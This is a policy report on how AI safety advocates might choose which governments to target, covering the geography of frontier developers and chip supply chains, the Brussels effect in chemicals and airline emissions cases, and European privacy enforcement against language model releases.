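# Choosing jurisdictions for AI safety advocacy

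## Where the firms, chips and regulators are, and how a government can reach a developer

AI safety advocacy is the work of persuading companies and governments to lower the risk that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. Most of it is ultimately aimed at a small group of companies called *frontier developers*, which train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of the day. These models are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Several of the best-known frontier developers have their headquarters within an hour's drive of each other in northern California.

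The governments that might change how these companies behave are much more spread out. An advocacy group rarely has the staff to work on all of them, so it picks a *venue*, meaning a government or public body whose decision it tries to influence. Political scientists call this choice "venue shopping" and have studied it in other fields. To choose a venue for AI, a group first needs to know where a developer's people, machines, suppliers and customers are, because a government's power over the developer depends on which of them it can reach.

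### Firms, chips, data centres and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a little to the south. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its main office in London but is controlled by its Californian parent. China's leading developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot in Beijing. As a rough count, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being much cited. The totals also keep changing. By September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) was citing South Korean science ministry figures of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea, which leave the ranking unchanged.

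The gap between the US and China is wider in revenue than in model counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

All these companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and producing them involves several countries. Nvidia, another Californian company, designs the chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, although its American expansion began operating in 2025. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) identifies the Dutch company ASML as the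 sole producer of the machines essential for these chips. The fast memory beside each processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japan and Europe supply wafers, optics, materials and production equipment.

A *chokepoint* is a stage of a supply chain, like TSMC's or ASML's, held by so few firms that a government controlling them can cut others off. Most chokepoints in AI are in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Rare earths are the big exception. In October, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

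Most of the finished chips go to the United States. Epoch AI tracks them through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging, the last stage of assembly, in Taiwan. It estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimates. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. The Chinese figures are also the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treat their figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

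Europe hosts little frontier computing power. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the EU's share at less than 5%. Epoch AI describes Germany, France and Japan as marginal in AI clusters, though all three are strong in older kinds of supercomputing.

As of July 2026, just over 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had capacity equal to roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026). Three of them were in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

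A chip's owner may be based in a different country from the chip. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they run data centres in many countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A government with authority over a cloud company therefore has some influence over the developers that rent from it.

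Paying customers are the hardest to locate, since developers publish so little about them. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese finance portal's report on the company's preparations to go public. That third includes Japan, India, Britain and all other foreign markets, so the EU's share is probably much smaller. About 47% of sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, so cloud companies, rather than Anthropic, bill many of its customers.

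### Four ways to reach a developer

Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish jurisdiction over developers, which the United States has, from jurisdiction over a market that developers want, which the EU has. They add a third possibility for states with neither, which is jurisdiction over the data centres on their own soil. Broadening this third category to include other inputs that developers need, and adding persuasion, gives four ways for a government to reach a developer.

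A government has the most direct authority over firms and people on its own territory. A developer's *home jurisdiction* is the state or country where it has its headquarters and where its leaders and main staff work. The government there can demand documents, impose fines, seek a court order or prosecute executives, even if the company sells nothing locally. It can also use export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology may go to a foreign country or person. In June 2026 the US government used them to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts.

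A government with no frontier developer at home can still set conditions on selling there. A *market access rule* is a requirement that a firm must meet to sell in a territory, wherever it has its offices. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a Californian company that offers a general-purpose model to European customers takes on legal duties. Companies that break such a rule face fines and the possible loss of the market, so its force depends on how much the market is worth to them. These rules are less effective for safety before a model is released, because a developer can use a powerful model inside its own laboratories for months before offering it to anyone, and conditions on sales constrain it much less during that time.

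A government can reach developers outside its jurisdiction by controlling an input they need. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip. The rule bound Nvidia, but it also affected Chinese developers who wanted the chips. The United States later reversed the decision. A country that hosts data centres could try something similar on a smaller scale. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe a proposal for legal checks when a developer's data and algorithms arrive at a data centre. Few countries could use it. In an October 2023 census, they found that six large cloud providers together had data centre regions in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those countries had regions offering the graphics processors that AI work needs.

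A chokepoint is awkward to use, even though it looks like the strongest hold a government can have. Cutting off supply limits what a developer can build next year but doesn't stop the machines it already has. It also reduces the supplier's sales and invites retaliation. For this reason, Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their positions in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, since they depend on American processors, models and cloud services. The country that hosts a chokepoint also doesn't always decide alone how to use it. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, including some chipmaking equipment. American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the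 controls strictly, and predicts something in between.

Finally, a government can influence a developer without legal force, through invitations, public commitments, technical help or embarrassment. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a *safety framework*, a document stating which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. No regulator could fine a company for breaking the promise. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, finds that middle powers (countries with advanced industry or diplomacy but no leading frontier developer) tend to favour such soft methods. They have few others because foreign companies hold most of the private power.

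According to the same CERRE study, a state needs both the ability and the will to control companies, and a state with only one has little effect on the companies. A map shows only the ability. Will changes with elections, trade disputes and the news, and it is the part that advocates have some chance of influencing.

### One model, several governments

Even within its home country, a company can be regulated by several authorities. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, the company is a Delaware corporation with its principal office in San Francisco and has applied to list on the Nasdaq exchange. So Delaware law sets the duties of its directors, California can regulate it as a local business, and the federal government can use securities law as well as export controls. CERRE notes an unresolved tension between the federal government and states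 such as California and New York, which have passed their own AI laws.

The locations of servers and customers give more governments authority over how a model is used. Suppose a hospital in Munich uses an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud, on a server in Ireland. German and EU rules cover the hospital's use of the model and its patients' data. Irish authorities can send someone to the data centre. The US government has authority over Anthropic and Amazon, and could order an end to the service without involving any European official. Developers outside the US can also depend on American companies. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, is backed by 44 companies and organisations and was picked by a Japanese state agency. But it plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction.

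These forms of leverage differ in strength. A government with the headquarters in its country can reach the people who decide what to train and when to release it. A government that hosts only the servers has less leverage, because the developer may be able to move the work to another country. A customer gives a government leverage over only that sale. States also write *extraterritorial rules*, laws that bind conduct or firms outside their territory, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that enforcing a law on computing infrastructure abroad can be difficult, and that other states may contest it. A fine is easier to collect from a company with local offices, bank accounts and revenue.

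### What to ask of each case

Governments have used all four methods on technology companies, with mixed results. To compare the cases, we can ask what the government demanded, what developers changed, whether the change applied in one market or worldwide, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether it lasted.

A developer's full compliance with a small request is poor evidence that a government has leverage over it. A government that asks for a summary of existing practice, and gets one, has not yet tested how much more it could obtain.

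Changes by developers need a scale, or any published document would count as a success. This one ranks changes by how deeply they affect the product. Paperwork ranks lowest. A written commitment gives employees, journalists and prosecutors something to hold the company to, but a company can simply write down what it was already doing and leave the model unchanged. A delayed release ranks higher. It costs the developer money and allows time for testing, or for others to prepare their defences, though the model eventually released may be identical to the one first planned. Altered training ranks highest because it changes the system itself. For instance, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data, which would affect every copy of the model. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that a change prevents more harm. A month's delay that lets software companies repair a serious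 flaw could easily do more good than a minor adjustment to training.

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework or check a release date, but training is mostly hidden from outsiders. Stanford HAI reports that several of the largest models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came without figures for dataset size or training time, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. If the record shows plenty of paperwork but few changes to training, this may be partly because changes to training are harder to see.

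Whether a change applies in one market or everywhere matters more for some harms than for others. A privacy safeguard that exists only in Europe still protects Europeans, but a safeguard against helping someone make a weapon protects them much less if the same model is available without it elsewhere. Whether a firm limits a change to one market depends largely on *divisibility*, meaning how cheaply it can make a separate version of its product for that market. When divisibility is low, a rule can reach further than intended. The June order applied to foreign nationals, but American users also lost access to the two Anthropic models because the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

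The hardest question to answer is whether a government's action changed what developers do. Developers have their own reasons to test their models, including concerns from business customers and staff, so a law passed after most companies have adopted a practice may not have caused any of them to adopt it. The law may still stop them from dropping the practice later. Good evidence usually comes from comparing one company's behaviour in two markets, or similar companies on either side of a rule's threshold. It is easier to check whether a measure lasted, and neither American example did. The US government reversed the H20 licence requirement and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models.

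## When one market's rules spread: chemicals, airline emissions and the Brussels effect

A market access rule leaves a company free to sell a different product elsewhere, but American shoppers still buy cosmetics that companies reformulated to satisfy European chemicals law. Political scientists and lawyers explained this long before anyone drafted an AI law. A failed attempt to charge foreign airlines for their emissions later showed that their explanation was incomplete.

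### Bradford's five conditions

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict consumer and environmental rules could become the norm in the rest of the United States. Companies wanted Californian customers, and making everything to one standard was cheaper than running two production lines. Vogel called this the "California effect".

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU, whose rules on food, chemicals, competition and privacy had influenced business far beyond its borders. She set out the theory again in *Exporting Standards* (2014) and expanded it into a book in 2020.

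The *Brussels effect* is *de facto* when companies follow an EU rule worldwide while other countries' laws stay the same, and *de jure* when other countries write similar rules into their own law. Bradford expects the de facto form to come first and help bring about the de jure form. An exporter that has already paid to meet the European standard would like its rivals at home to pay too, so it may lobby its own government to copy the rule. A smaller company that sells only at home has the opposite interest, because it gains while only exporters bear the cost.

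This happens only if five conditions hold. One is that the market must be large, though its influence on a particular company depends on how much the company sells there compared with what it could sell elsewhere. An EU directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals, changed little at American carmakers, who exported almost no cars to Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers, who had a strong presence there, adapted.

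The government must also have *regulatory capacity*, meaning officials who understand the industry and can fine a company or bar it from the market. And its standards must be strict. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets all the others, so a lax rule has no influence abroad, however big the market. Bradford traces European strictness partly to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has measured the risk. American agencies generally have to quantify the risk first. This difference isn't permanent, since until the 1980s the United States was usually the stricter of the two.

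The target of the rule must be unable to move away, a property that economists call inelasticity. European shoppers stay in Europe however the EU regulates shampoo, but capital moves easily, so a European tax on financial transactions could send traders to another financial centre.

Even when all those conditions are met, a company may obey the rule in Europe and sell something different elsewhere. The rule spreads only if the company's product or conduct is what Bradford calls *non-divisible*, meaning that it can't practically be varied between markets. The usual reason is economies of scale, but the law can have the same effect. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had already cleared the deal, but it fell through everywhere because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Other products and practices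 are easy to vary by market. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes, and a multinational can give its German staff longer holidays than its American staff.

People often use "Brussels effect" loosely, for almost any European influence on foreign rules. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four things that the phrase can mean:

- An EU law applies directly to companies abroad, with penalties.
- A foreign legislature copies the law, as Greenleaf suggests Chile is doing with the AI Act.
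- Companies adopt the EU standard worldwide of their own accord, which is Bradford's de facto effect.
- The EU gets its standard into an international agreement or technical standard, which other countries then put into their own law.

An advocate who hopes for a Brussels effect needs to know whether it is likely to come from companies adopting a standard worldwide or from foreign parliaments copying it, because that determines whether to persuade managers or legislators.

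### Chemicals: a rule that spread

The EU adopted its chemicals regulation, REACH, in 2006. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it with safety data before selling it in Europe, and regulators can restrict or ban the most dangerous substances. The regulation covers roughly 30,000 chemicals. The American chemical industry, then worth about $600 billion, opposed it, and the US government tried hard to stop it, but the EU adopted it anyway.

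Several large companies then changed their products worldwide. Bradford, drawing on later work by Vogel, reports that Dow Chemical announced it would make all its production consistent with REACH, including what it sold outside Europe. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products. Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

All five conditions held. Few big chemical or cosmetics companies could do without European customers, and those customers would stay in Europe. The EU set up an agency to run the register and could keep unregistered substances off the market. REACH was stricter than American law because it made companies supply the safety data. A company that keeps two formulas for one lipstick needs two sets of ingredients, tests and stock, which is expensive for a product sold under a global brand.

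The evidence is limited because the examples are all big multinationals, and Dow's comes from the company's own announcement. The examples also don't show how many firms kept a cheaper formula for other markets, or how many would have reformulated anyway to please their customers. Still, a new formula changes the product itself, which most rules don't achieve. The equivalent for an AI developer would be changing how it trains its models.

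REACH had less influence on American law. California followed the EU's lead on chemicals, but in the early years American producers did not campaign for a federal version of REACH in the way the theory would suggest, apparently because they saw too little business advantage in it.

### Airline emissions: a rule that home governments stopped

The EU's emissions trading system requires companies to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2012 the EU extended it to all airlines that use European airports, counting emissions from the entire flight. According to figures Bradford cites, about 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace, 29% over the United States, 37% over Canada and 25% over the high seas. The airline needed permits for all of them. If it refused, it faced a fine and possibly a ban from European airports.

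In theory, this rule had as good a chance of spreading as REACH. No major airline could give up flying to London, Paris and Frankfurt, and the airports couldn't move. Bradford used the scheme as an example of technical non-divisibility, since an airline couldn't comply for only the European part of a journey. An airline could stop on an Atlantic island to shorten the leg covered by the scheme, but passengers would prefer a faster flight.

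Opponents of the airline emissions charge threatened to buy Boeing aircraft instead of Airbus. Bradford considered such retaliation, but thought that a trade war would often cost the threatening country too much and that world trade rules would restrain it. In earlier disputes over competition law, the United States had threatened sanctions and then conceded that it had no power to change EU law.

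This time the airlines' governments went further, and in February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining the scheme without official permission. In a German news report in *Verkehr*, Knauth (2026) recalls that the United States, India and China saw the charge as an intrusion on their sovereignty. They threatened measures such as limiting traffic rights, the permissions airlines need to serve a country.

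The US Senate passed a bill against the scheme in September 2012, and the president signed it on 27 November. Under the U.S. Congress' *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), the transportation secretary "shall prohibit" American airlines from taking part, but only after finding that a ban is in the public interest. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, pointed out this condition in *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*.

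The EU backed down before the American bill became law. On 9 November the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, started a political process towards a global scheme. Three days later the EU paused its charge on intercontinental flights, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. House passes superfluous bill to stop airlines* (2012). The House of Representatives passed the bill the day after that, so the finished law can't have caused the pause. The Senate vote, the Chinese ban and the threats over traffic rights may well have, and the ICAO process gave the EU a respectable reason to stop.

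A House committee's notice of the signing, *The "European Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act"*, calls the pause a one-year postponement, but it has lasted nearly 14 years. As of July 2026, the scheme applied only to flights within the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026).

### Why retaliation worked

Bradford lists four ways Washington can respond to a European rule: copy it, press the EU to change it, negotiate a common standard, or do nothing. She does not include forbidding American firms to comply. Such a ban directly undermines the Brussels effect, which depends on companies deciding that complying is cheaper than leaving. Chinese airlines had to choose between risking a European fine and defying their own government by buying permits without its permission. The dispute then becomes one between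 governments, and its outcome depends on what each can do to the other.

California has always had a similar weakness, because federal law can displace state law (*preemption*). Bradford thought the EU was free of this problem, but a foreign ban on complying with EU rules comes close to recreating it.

The US government opposed both REACH and the airline charge, but only REACH survived, so US opposition alone can't explain the difference. The charge was more vulnerable partly because aviation agreements rest on reciprocity. A government that dislikes a European charge can threaten European airlines' access to its own airports, but governments had no equally easy way to retaliate over chemicals. The charge also applied mostly to fuel that airlines burned outside Europe, whereas REACH applied to goods that entered Europe.

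Greenleaf's distinction also applies to the airline charge, which was an EU law applied directly to foreign companies and did not rely on their adopting a European standard elsewhere. No airline had a reason to buy European permits for a flight from Chicago to Tokyo. The charge was non-divisible only because the EU claimed authority over the whole flight, and other governments could dispute that claim. The case is therefore a good test of what happens when a home government objects, though it reveals little about whether companies spread EU standards voluntarily.

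The EU's latest proposal suggests that it has learned to avoid the most powerful objectors. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to charge for flights that leave Europe for destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029. That area includes Istanbul and Dubai but not the United States, China or India. Some EU officials say the limit is meant to avoid escalating tensions with the Trump administration, according to *SUA, ''profund îngrijorate'' că UE ar putea extinde ETS la zborurile internaționale* (2026), a report by the Romanian news agency Agerpres. The limit also has a commercial motive. Knauth points out that the area includes the home airports of Turkish Airlines, Emirates and Qatar Airways, which have taken much of the Asian traffic from European carriers.

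Leaving out the large countries did not end the opposition. The United States still denounced the plan, and airlines complained that they would pay twice, as Reuters' *Airlines decry ‘double whammy’ from proposed EU carbon charge* (2026) reports. In November, Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the plan at ICAO, according to *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026), from the trade news site airliners.de.

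The EU lost its charge on intercontinental flights, but the charge did have one lasting result, a softer international agreement. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA, a global scheme that requires most airlines to offset the growth in their emissions from international flights. Annie Petsonk, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, had credited the EU law with getting ICAO to act. Her organisation supported the law, so she had a reason to think so, but the timing of ICAO's announcement in 2012 fits her account.

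### A forecast for AI

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The draft concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely for parts of the law.

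Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful addition to the theory is their account of what it costs a software company to keep two versions of a product. Some requirements force what they call "early forking", where a developer has to change something fundamental early on and then maintain two technical systems. The company may save money by selling the compliant version everywhere. They therefore expected EU rules to spread for products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread. They thought rules for credit scoring and many government uses were less likely to, because those markets are more regional.

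They saw only a "modest chance" that companies would extend the Act's notices to users, such as labels on AI-generated images, beyond Europe. Companies could easily remove a label in other markets, so they wouldn't keep it to save money, but removing it might make them look dishonest.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that large general-purpose models, which they called foundation models, "may also" experience a de facto effect, although the draft did not class them as high-risk. Other companies build products on such a model, and its developer may want those products to satisfy EU requirements by default. Siegmann and Anderljung also anticipated that lawmakers might add specific duties for these models, which the EU later did.

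They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU's rules. They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect American law to be stricter than the EU's, but they suggested that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones.

Others were less optimistic. Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings in 2022, predicted a limited Brussels effect. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) expects governments to borrow selectively from one another as they work out which AI rules are effective, rather than follow a single rule-setter. This is partly because the risks of AI are much less certain than the familiar problems, such as privacy and defamation, that earlier EU digital laws dealt with.

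Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast would be confirmed only if an EU rule led developers to give the same safeguard to users in, say, Brazil without a Brazilian law requiring it. If developers added safeguards only for European users, or launched later in Europe, that would count against the forecast.

### Which conditions are doubtful for a model on a server

A frontier developer usually keeps its model on servers and lets customers use it over the internet, so it can vary its product by market much more easily than a lipstick maker can. The developer can estimate a user's location from their connection or billing address, then add a filter, remove a feature or show a warning only in Europe. Location is easier to check than nationality, which the American order of June 2026 used as its test. Bradford herself warned that technology companies might find ways to separate services that, at the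 time, they had to run as one.

Training is much harder to divide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year in lost sales outside Europe because customers there prefer the model without it. If the developer can switch the safeguard off by country for $5 million a year, it will keep two versions. If the safeguard has to be added during training and a second model would cost $200 million a year, the developer will sell the European version everywhere. A single EU law can contain both kinds of requirement, so parts of it may spread while others stay in Europe.

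The condition that the target can't move away is also weaker than it looks. European users stay put, but a developer can launch in Europe a few months late instead of complying at once or leaving for good. It loses some sales but gives its lawyers and engineers more time. Release dates under European privacy law offer a way to check how often developers delay.

The size of the European market is not decisive by itself, since Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue in the United States. A developer short of computing power can also offer the processor time its European customers would have used to customers elsewhere, so losing European sales for a while may cost it less than it would cost a manufacturer with spare capacity.

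Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's regulatory capacity highly. But the officials who enforced REACH could draw on decades of toxicology, while tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are much newer and much of the expertise is inside the companies. Strictness also depends on politics, and by August 2025 Crum was reporting that pressure from Washington and European companies had led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act.

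An advocate who wants a European rule to protect people elsewhere has good reason to target training, because that is the stage where making a separate version for Europe costs developers the most. But American developers do most of their training outside Europe. A European rule on that training would be open to the same objection as charging airlines for emissions over Canada, which is that Europe is regulating activity outside its territory. The US government has already shown that it will object.

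## European privacy law and 375 language model releases

European law applied to the training of AI models years before ChatGPT existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018, a few weeks before OpenAI released its first GPT model. Developers have had eight years since then to decide whether to change their models for everyone, change them only for Europeans, or keep some products out of Europe.

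### Why training falls under privacy law

The GDPR covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, even if the company has no European office. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, so even a developer with few European customers could face a large fine.

The law regulates the use of "personal data", meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it copied from the web, where people's names, addresses and life stories are common. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the British regulator worries the text may also include email signatures and passwords, which someone could later extract from the model.

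A developer that trains on such text needs a lawful basis. It can't ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so the practical alternative is "legitimate interest", which requires the developer's reasons for using the data to outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object, and can ask the company to correct or delete what it holds about them. This is much harder to do with a trained model than with a customer database, because the model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers with no separate entry for each person.

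Information about health, religion or politics has extra protection. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, none of the exceptions that allow companies to use it fits model training neatly, and developers can't always tell beforehand whether they will collect it. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate, suggest that accidental collection may be acceptable in some cases. One condition is that the processing resembles a search engine's.

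A strict regulator could therefore use the GDPR to demand changes to training itself.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The first big test came from Italy. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, and the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about it in the press, according to its *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and told the regulator it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

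The Garante's *ChatGPT* statement of 12 April set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to restore the service. It had to publish a clear notice about its use of personal data and show it to people before they signed up. It had to rely on consent or legitimate interest to train on users' data, and could no longer argue that the training was necessary to fulfil its contract with them. It had to let people correct or delete false statements that ChatGPT made about them, and let them object to the use of their data, even if they had never used the service. Users in Italy also had to declare that they were adults. OpenAI had until September to introduce a proper age verification system.

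ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had made some changes only for Italians, such as a welcome screen with links to the new privacy policy. It gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of the training data, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* records. The Garante said that OpenAI had provided some of the new information to Europeans and "in some cases, also non-European users", according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). But on the page explaining how it trained its models, OpenAI told readers that they could object only "in certain jurisdictions", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted.

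The Garante almost certainly caused these changes, since OpenAI made them within weeks and they closely matched its demands. The changes were mostly paperwork, though. The opt-out form affected training, because OpenAI had to leave out the chats of people who used it, but removing some conversations would hardly alter what the model could do.

The Garante had less success with penalties. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. By then OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" a company with a European base deals mainly with the regulator in that country. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine. According to legal scholars quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether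 OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

No other European regulator has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The threat of losing a market got OpenAI to act within a month, whereas the fine took more than a year and a half, and a court overturned it.

Blocking a service puts pressure on a company only if the company wants to return to the market. In January 2025 the Garante restricted two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. But DeepSeek does not ignore every European regulator, since it was one of ten developers that had made or promised changes to their data practices in Britain by October 2026.

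### Meta's training pause and missing models

The Irish regulator has come closer to changing how models are trained. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta went ahead in May 2025 after adding clearer notices, an easier way to object, filters on the model's output and steps to remove identifying details from the data, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The regulator also took X, Elon Musk's social network, to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently.

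Meta also held back products. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta still planned to release them in Britain, which has similar data protection law. The text-only Llama 3.1 remained available to Europeans. The following year Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and its chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after they launched in the United States.

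### The record across 375 releases

These are the cases that made the news, and they may be unusual. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a broader count, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and compares when each reached the United States, the EU and Britain.

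Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the 375 releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The total is 68 instances, though a model delayed or withheld in both markets appears to count twice. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. It also had an unusually large amount of personal data in dispute, since it owns Facebook and Instagram and wanted to train on users' posts.

The best models were usually released in Europe without delay. The researchers checked which model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and found that the top model was never delayed in Britain and was delayed only once in the EU. In 2024, Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model, in the EU 71 days after the US. But European software companies could build it into their products from the first day, because Anthropic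 opened its API, the connection that programmers use, in both places at once.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies' legal departments had matured, or that regulators had made the rules clearer. The count leaves out models that developers gave only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos. It also ends just before the US order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline. The researchers think American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

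The researchers used public sources to identify the most likely reason for each delay. They "tentatively" attributed 56 of the 68 delays mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three fall into neither group.

These attributions are uncertain because outsiders know little about a company's reasons beyond what it tells them. A company that wants looser privacy law can blame the GDPR for a launch that would have been late anyway. It may also have several reasons, so the study calls regulation the primary cause but not necessarily the only one. The overall finding is still fairly sturdy, because regulation would account for 60% of all the instances even if the researchers were wrong about 15 of the 56.

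The comparison with Britain provides some independent evidence. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so the two rates should be similar if only the text of the law mattered. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Developers were responding to investigations, urgent orders and court applications, and to uncertainty about what would come next, even though the regulators' only final decision on ChatGPT's launch ended in an annulled fine. Language could also explain part of the gap, since a model that works well only in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for France.

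### Different treatment for European data

GovAI's study can't show whether developers changed their models worldwide, because it compares the timing of European and American releases. A model launched everywhere on the same day would count as on time whether its developer had altered it to satisfy the GDPR or ignored the law completely.

In most of the individual cases, developers restricted only some products or regions. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in one country. Meta kept its multimodal models out of the EU while offering text models there, and Anthropic held back a website but not the model behind it. The clearest worldwide change was some extra information about how OpenAI uses data, which takes almost no effort to show to everyone.

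Even training is easier to divide by region than the theory suggests. A developer doesn't need a separate European model if it can sort the data by where people live. X could leave Europeans' posts out of Grok's training data and keep everyone else's. The resulting model is the same worldwide, but only Europeans gain privacy from the change.

Meta also withdrew generative AI tools in Brazil, but only after the country's data protection authority had acted against the company's data policy. Brazilian law borrows heavily from the GDPR, so this looks more like the de jure Brussels effect than the de facto one.

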